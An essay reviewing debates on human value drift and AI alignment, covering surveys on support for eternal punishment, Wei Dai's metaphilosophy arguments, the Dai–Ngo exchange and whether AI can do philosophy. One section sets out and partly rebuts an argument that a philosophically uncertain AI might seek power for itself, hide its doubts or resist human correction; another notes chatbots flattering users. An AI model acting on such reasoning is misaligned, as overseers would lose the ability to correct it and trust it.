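David Althaus (2024), in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, worried more about malevolence (traits such as sadism and psychopathy) and ideological fanaticism than about ordinary selfishness or bias. He gave two reasons. First, fanatics, and malevolent people who approve of their own urges, would deliberately resist changing their minds, though he noted that some people with malevolent traits would get rid of them if they could. Second, fanatics and malevolent people may see other people's suffering as good in itself, so their influence could make the future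 terrible rather than merely disappointing.

He was less worried about selfish consumers, because most people care somewhat about strangers and animals, and technology could make it cheaper to act on that concern. A commenter answered that technology had also brought factory farming, which made meat cheaper but morally worse. Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to expect technical progress to improve people's morals. He also cited a pilot study in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners.

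A much larger survey followed in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an early 2026 essay by Althaus, Clare Harris and others. It concerned an extreme kind of retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering does no further good. The researchers asked 3,082 adults in six countries what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. They kept the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age, and gave reasonably consistent percentages, meaning that the two added up to no more than 110%.

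Participants rated three statements about eternal punishment on a seven-point scale, where five or more counted as agreement. The researchers classed people as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed and met two other conditions. They had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, from eleven options that began with "not at all". They also had to say that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever.

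| Statement (paraphrased) | Met all three conditions: US, UK, Pakistan | Met all three conditions: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, people should create one to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

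When asked about humanity alone, more than half of the participants said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. Religious teaching about hell cannot fully explain this, since most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

### Doubts about the data

Dai was among the first to question the results, in an exchange under the forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025). OscarD preferred an American lead in AI to one by the Chinese Communist Party. Dai had objected that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. In February 2026 Althaus replied that, if the survey held up, concern about eternal punishment would count against a future dominated by China.

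Dai then found a table in the survey's supplementary files that seemed to show a quarter of Chinese participants condemning at least 58% of humanity to eternal pain. Dai thought this "so crazy" that people must have answered at random or the researchers had mixed up the results. Althaus explained that the table included almost everyone, even people who had failed the attention checks. Among those who passed, a quarter of the Chinese participants condemned at least 10% of humanity. Dai replied that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the ones who passed were probably less reliable too, and suggested using response times to estimate how careless people had been.

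Harris replied that the survey had not recorded response times for individual questions, but that someone answering at random would be very unlikely to meet the combined criterion. A rough calculation supports this. A person clicking at random has a three in seven chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a one in eleven chance of choosing "forever", and will almost always put the slider at 1% or more. About 4% of random answerers would therefore meet all three conditions, well below the figures for any country.

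Harris also reported that the overall result hardly changed when the team put back everyone who had failed the checks. If those people had been clicking at random, including them should have pulled the figure down toward 4%. Many of them must therefore have leaned toward harsh answers, perhaps without reading closely, which makes the stable result less reassuring. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges that someone in a hurry may treat such a question as a chance to boo evil people. Neither the attention checks nor the combined criterion would reliably catch this.

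Comparisons between countries are especially weak. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the checks. About half of those who passed wanted to create hell, a quarter also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. The American and British figures come from a different recruitment website than those for the other four countries. On that website, 39% of Americans called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% on the other website, which is much closer to the national figure. Stricter checks left 748 people, whose answers were similar but slightly less harsh. The survey is decent evidence that more than a few people will endorse eternal torture when asked, but it doesn't reliably show which countries have the most of them.

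These people may also not have meant what they said. Few of them would torture anyone themselves, and many may have wanted only to express disgust. The essay's answer is that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey question. Even so, an AI that tried to do what its user really wanted would have reason to check whether the user meant it.

The survey did not test Dai's claim that competition for status produces such views, but some results suggest a possible link. People who wanted to create hell were somewhat more likely to say that they would do more for their group than any other member would (correlation about 0.30), or more for their religion than any other follower (about 0.34). Both statements are about outdoing other members of one's own group. But the correlation with sadism was similar (0.25), and none of these correlations establishes causation.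 The essay separately describes "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to propose ever crueler punishments. This is Dai's mechanism applied to punishment, and the essay labels it speculative.

### Whether thinking softens people

The essay argues that reflection would not moderate fanatics' views, because coherent extrapolated volition gives weight to the kind of person someone wishes to be, and a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt. Some survey evidence suggests that this attitude is common well beyond fanatics. About 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence, and in the World Values Survey over 90% of Pakistanis said that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Yet Pakistan had one of the lower rates of support for eternal punishment. If its figures are even roughly right, refusal to revise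 beliefs can be widespread in a country where cruel beliefs are less common.

Experiments on deliberation give mixed results. In one encouraging case, *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares* (2016) reports that people in the United States and India who deliberated cared more about the total payoff and less about how their own share compared with others'. Caring about one's relative share resembles caring about status, so this is some evidence that thinking can weaken a competitive motive. But the experiment involved dividing money, and the result may not extend to giving up moral convictions that one's friends admire.

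In another experiment, *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (2019) found that prompting people to rely on intuition made them less willing to approve of harming some people for the greater good, but didn't change their views on whether one should help strangers as much as friends and family. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that favoring one's own people was so useful to human ancestors that the tendency now persists even when people deliberate.

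Neither experiment was about punishment. OscarD proposed a more direct test, in which a chatbot would interview the people who had consistently endorsed eternal punishment and gently nudge them toward caring more about suffering. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closest to this test. In that study, chatbots argued for stricter or more lenient moral standards. Compared with a control conversation, these conversations modestly shifted participants' views on how severely to punish wrongdoers right afterward, but this overall effect had disappeared two weeks later.

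Chatbots that argued for leniency had no significant effect on punishment, while those that argued for strictness appeared to make people more punitive at the two-week follow-up. The second result is shaky because the reported effect is enormous but only just statistically significant, which suggests that it came from a handful of people. The researchers had also told the chatbots to change how immoral an act seemed, rather than how much punishment it deserved, and people may judge these separately. In any case, a short conversation with a persuasive chatbot is a poor substitute for years of reflection among people who are free to disagree.

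## Whose reasoning should guide AI

Reflection can improve people's values only if they reflect well, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. In the years after "Morality is Scary", Dai came to see this as the central problem of AI alignment, ahead of the more technical puzzles about decision-making and probability that people on LessWrong usually debate.

### Helping someone whose values keep changing

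In *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, Dai asks what it would mean for an AI to help somebody. The question is fairly easy to answer if the person knows their values may be mistaken and wants to think them through. The AI can keep that person safe, gather resources for them and let them do that thinking, without needing a theory of what values are. Dai thinks alignment researchers have avoided the hard questions by imagining that the AI will serve someone like themselves.

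Aligning an AI with someone is especially hard when they have no interest in philosophy and ordinary contact with other people can push their words and choices to extremes. Suppose such a person is a Confucian at twenty and a communist at forty. To decide which of these values to serve, if either, an AI has to answer a question in metaethics. It could instead do the philosophy for the person, which Dai compares to doing their homework, but then it has to be able to do philosophy well.

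Dai describes philosophy as work on confusing problems for which nobody has usable, explicitly understood methods. Mathematicians can say what counts as a proof, but philosophers have no comparable account of what would settle a question about value. Metaphilosophy is the search for such an account, for example by asking what philosophical problems have in common. If nobody finds one, Dai expects developers to give people power anyway and hope for the best.

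Dai also thinks careful, skeptical philosophy is very rare. Dai estimates that it has about 10,000 practitioners, whom everyone else ignores, and suggests that it may exist only in English-speaking countries, by historical accident. In this account, most people learn a philosophy such as Confucianism or Marxism when young and either never question it or switch to another that is just as vague. The account is too sweeping. For example, Gottlob Frege and the Vienna Circle, who did much to found analytic philosophy, wrote in German. But Dai's argument requires only that most people don't examine their values this way, which is much easier to believe.

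### Whether there is a right way to reflect

The reader who shared Dai's concern but rejected moral realism also raised a practical problem. If alignment researchers propose a procedure for reflecting or voting, they will have to persuade everyone else that it is fair, and some people will suspect them of selfish or even fascist motives. So public agreement matters whether or not a correct procedure exists.

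Dai accepted that people who consider metaethics solved can still worry about bad reflection, but objected to the reader's phrase "as an anti-realist". In Dai's experience, people in AI safety state positions in metaethics more confidently than they would in other areas of philosophy. An alignment plan built on the wrong position could make bad reflection more likely.

The reader is right that people can list known ways for reflection to go wrong, and guard against them, without first settling what values are. But such a list offers little protection against mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, and Dai worries about those too.

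In another comment, the same reader suggested that Dai overestimates the difficulty by confusing uncertainty with indecision. People are uncertain when a question has a right answer they don't know, and indecisive when they face incompatible ways of reasoning, none of which is the correct one. The two states feel alike, but research helps only with uncertainty, while an indecisive person eventually has to choose. Another commenter concluded from this that if there is no right way to do philosophy, AI cannot discover it for us, so people need to decide which ways they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves.

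In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades given the slow progress in metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. Dai therefore favors a long pause in AI development in the meantime. One respondent pointed out that people have worked on some of these problems for centuries, so a pause of a few decades might not be enough. Another was sure that no pause of useful length would ever happen. The slow progress Dai cites in favor of a long pause also suggests that the pause might end before the work is finished.

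Another critic wanted Dai to aim lower, guessing that philosophy and politics together could secure 80 or 90% of the future's value while people kept disagreeing. This critic also feared that advocates would use an unsolvable problem to justify a pause in AI development. The reply was that at least a few people should work on metaphilosophy, because if our habits of thought are badly wrong, we will also misjudge which problems are worth working on.

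Dai partly blames Yudkowsky's influence for alignment researchers' neglect of philosophy. Dai says they inherited his beliefs that metaethics is solved, that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs, and that the remaining problems are not very hard. Dai compares AI companies without professional philosophers to a company that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher Dai knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell of Anthropic. But physicists agree on enough physics to tell the engineers which designs will fail, and philosophers lack that kind of agreement. Dai would presumably reply that a civilization with so few competent philosophers is not ready to build the AI these companies are working on.

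One respondent thought theoretical computer science had finally made these problems tractable by restating them in its own terms. Another replied that the restatement would remove everything that makes people care about them.

### The dispute with Richard Ngo

Dai wants more people to base changes in their morality on careful philosophical reasoning instead of status games. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, disputed this in an exchange around April 2025. Ngo agreed that careful reasoning is one source of moral progress, but thought political activism, psychology and emotional health were about as important.

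Dai answered that none of these currently holds progress back. Dai thought the strongest conclusion of careful reasoning so far was that people are still very far from knowing what they should value, so they should preserve "normative option value", the ability to do the best thing, with as many resources as possible, once they know what it is. Dai thought this idea had not spread because the vast majority of people don't care about working such things out.

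Ngo replied that classical liberals had reached a similar policy without the philosophy. They resist expansionist dictatorships, defend democracy and free speech, and favor economic growth, which all keep options open. Ngo put more trust in rules of thumb such as "don't kill people", which work even when nobody can trace all of an action's consequences. He added that the world might be better off with less philosophy, since elites have tended to be the most rabid believers in communism, libertarianism and religion, while ordinary people took them less seriously.

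Dai objected that most of those intellectuals had not been careful. Ngo then questioned the word "careful". He thought he and Dai agreed that most academic analytic philosophy is bad, partly because of who enters each field. Most philosophers of religion, for instance, believe in God. He also thought LessWrong's leading figure had not been careful enough about his main subject for his work to be reliably valuable. Ngo suspected that "careful thinking" had come to mean whatever Dai believed had made him successful. Ngo said that he does his own best work by being less careful than other people, proposing half-formed ideas and then improving them. Dai did not object to this, as long as nobody sounds too confident about such ideas.

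Ngo asked for historical cases where careful reasoning, or the lack of it, had made the biggest difference. Dai listed social Darwinism, revolutions based on flawed ideologies, and AI labs that try to save the world by racing each other as harmful failures. Dai's positive examples were the concept of the naturalistic fallacy, which tempered many bad moral philosophies, and the wide awareness of moral uncertainty among AI researchers, who now rarely propose giving AI the one true morality.

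Dai's most developed example was China's change from monarchy to republic under Sun Yat-sen. Dai had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write up the argument. In this account, Enlightenment thinkers treated rights as natural and self-evident, so reformers thought declaring them was enough. Had the reformers understood that rights depend on courts, laws and habits of tolerance, on this view, they might have worked gradually with the weakening Qing dynasty or with a strongman such as Yuan Shikai, and China might have avoided the warlord years and communist rule. Yuan is an awkward choice because he did become president, then dissolved parliament and had himself proclaimed emperor. The example shows that a confident political theory can do harm, but it does little to show that better philosophy would have prevented it.

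The examples are also judged in hindsight, and once an idea has turned out badly, it is easy to call the reasoning behind it careless. Dai's standard can guide people only if they can recognize careful reasoning before they see the results. Dai did make one such judgment early on, warning Yudkowsky that his institute's plan to race to build the first safe AI would probably fail and backfire. Dai thinks the plan helped inspire the founding of DeepMind and the race that followed. The forecast is impressive, but it is only one, and Dai both made it and chose it as an example.

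Dai concedes that LessWrong may well have increased the risk from AI overall, but attributes this mostly to insufficient care and competing status games. Dai also thinks a little philosophy may worsen a person's judgment before more philosophy improves it, and so does not push random people into the subject. Dai is even reluctant to spread ideas among people who don't care about careful reasoning, because they might act on the ideas too confidently.

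Ngo preferred to work on the motives behind status games. He traced much harmful status-seeking to fear, and described extreme morality as one part of a person seizing control from the others. In the medicinal broth example, that part overrides the parts that don't want to lose any flesh. People in groups can also push each other to demand more than any of them would want individually. Ngo thought that less fear and more cooperation, within and between people, would greatly reduce value drift. Dai doubted that people can become much less concerned with status, and thought the change might be dangerous because that concern supports much of human morality and holds society together.

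The status-game diagnosis also applies to Dai's own standard, and Dai never claimed otherwise. Dai admitted to probably being as status-oriented as Yudkowsky, and differed from him only in playing fewer games. Dai needs a game in which good reasoning reliably wins. Competition for status does little damage in mathematics, because rivals can check each other's proofs. In philosophy, competitors judge each other without such a check, and they may reward people for seeming careful. A successful metaphilosophy would supply the check, but until then Dai is asking people to trust a community's judgment of its own work.

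Ngo's liberal institutions offer some protection here, since they limit the harm any group can do, including philosophers. But they work best when nobody has overwhelming power, and Dai worries about AI that would provide it. Ngo thinks the powerful should aim to increase weaker people's power instead of their welfare, because it is much harder for a conqueror to claim to be empowering the conquered than to be improving their lives. But Dai fears what unreflective people would do once an AI had empowered them.

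### An AI with doubts about serving people

Dai's main hope, apart from a lasting pause in AI development, had been AI that is both aligned with humans and very good at philosophy. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai explained why these two qualities may conflict.

Since nobody has solved metaethics, a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about it. Such an AI cannot be certain that it should do what humans want, because several of the positions it would have to take seriously give it reasons not to. If there are objective moral facts, it should presumably follow them when they conflict with human wishes. If an agent's real values are those it would reach after ideal reflection, the AI has real values of its own, which may not match anyone else's.

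Dai thinks competent humans in this position should gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes while they work out what is right. By the same reasoning, a competent AI might do this for itself instead of serving people. It could then look very much like the power-seeking machine that alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

Training could hide the conflict without removing it. Developers who reward an AI for being aligned may teach it to believe firmly that there are no moral facts, because that belief makes serving humans look safe. The AI might instead profess uncertainty about metaethics but never apply it to its own values, or it might conceal its doubts. A related problem is that an AI that accepts human correction would often be corrected by people who understand the question less well than it does.

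This is a strong argument against moral certainty but a weaker one against having AI serve people. A doctor who doubts every theory of ethics can still have good reason to follow patients' wishes. An AI that doubts its own moral judgment also has a reason to let others check it, at least while they can still catch some of its errors. Dai also assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs affect what it does. One commenter questioned whether they have to, and imagined separate systems, with some doing philosophy without any sense of themselves as agents, some planning on behalf of human institutions, and others following instructions. The commenter was unsure whether this would remove the conflict, but it would at least leave people to decide which philosophical conclusions to act on.

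Letting the AI follow its own moral reasoning would also be risky. A commenter on *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems* noted that an AI devoted to objective morality would be safe for people only if it discovered the moral truth, cared about it, and found that this truth required keeping humans alive.

### Panels of philosophers and ordinary citizens

If people keep the power to correct an AI, someone has to decide which corrections to make. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter took Dai to be hoping that philosophers with connections to AI labs would find the answers and build them in permanently. The commenter suggested improving on this by forming 20 random groups of philosophers, later picking one group by lot, and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years. Each group would have only a 5% chance of affecting anything, and only in the distant future,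 which might keep its members honest.

Another commenter objected that people would then have to align whatever body controls the AI, so the plan only adds another layer. The proposer was not convinced that aligning that body is the same problem as aligning the AI, and with some reason. A lottery and a delay reduce what a philosopher can gain by pleasing the present public or a powerful sponsor. But they don't stop members of a group from competing for each other's admiration, which is the kind of competition Dai described. Someone must also decide who counts as a philosopher before the draw.

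Ordinary citizens are another possible source of guidance. In the same discussion under Dai's draft, a commenter recommended work by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how ChatGPT should answer hard questions, including one about a Christian girl considering an abortion. The institute tried to steer people away from ideology by asking what they would do in a real situation, which value is wiser in which context, and whether a third value could balance two that conflict. The institute says this helped Republicans and Democrats agree.

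This is encouraging because it suggests that people can agree about a contested moral issue without first agreeing on a moral theory. It helps less with Dai's problem, because the participants themselves judge which values are wiser. A community that admires unshaken faith could use the same method and rank faith above doubt.

### Whether AI could do the philosophy

Dai has warned for several years that AI may be especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and neither is available in these fields. Developers can test a computer program by running it, but no similar test exists for a claim about the nature of value. AI might therefore speed up science, coding and the manipulation of people much more than it speeds up the thinking needed to use these abilities well. In June 2026, Fin Moorhouse interviewed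 Dai for Forethought's podcast, and one of their questions was whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their technical skill.

Dai has also noted that AI might instead eventually accelerate philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results, as scientists often do. This would require AI that can tell good arguments from bad ones.

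Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is much more hopeful than Dai about relying on AI's reasoning. In an interview with Forethought, he argued that handing the most important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. Like Dai, he thinks that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe. He leans toward asking AI to do what is objectively good instead of what people would want on reflection, and expects the two to coincide in the end. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he acknowledges that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, but thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy anyway.

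He and Moorhouse discussed training AI systems with different principles of reasoning to see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence that the conclusions are right, as it is with independent witnesses. But AI systems that learn from the same human writing are not very independent, and could agree because they inherited the same mistakes. Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could reliably improve their philosophy by evaluating themselves. They also discussed the danger that developers would reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them, and so lock in mediocre ones. An AI trained this way would learn to repeat its developers' morality, including whatever they had picked up from their own status games.

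Dai fears that AI could even slow philosophy down. An AI that is better at producing plausible arguments than sound ones could persuade people of falsehoods, or convince them that their own bad ideas are good. Dai sees early signs of this in reports of chatbots that flatter their users or reinforce their delusions. Different people may also get different answers from AI, and Dai wondered what answers Elon Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his company's chatbot.

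Honest AI would not remove the difficulty. Dai pictures a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree already disagree about what follows from it. AI can extend the tree quickly, perhaps until no human can read it in time to answer urgent questions about how to use new technologies. Many people would then be tempted to let the AI decide. Even if the AI's advice were good, the people in power would have to trust it, and they might never think to ask for it.
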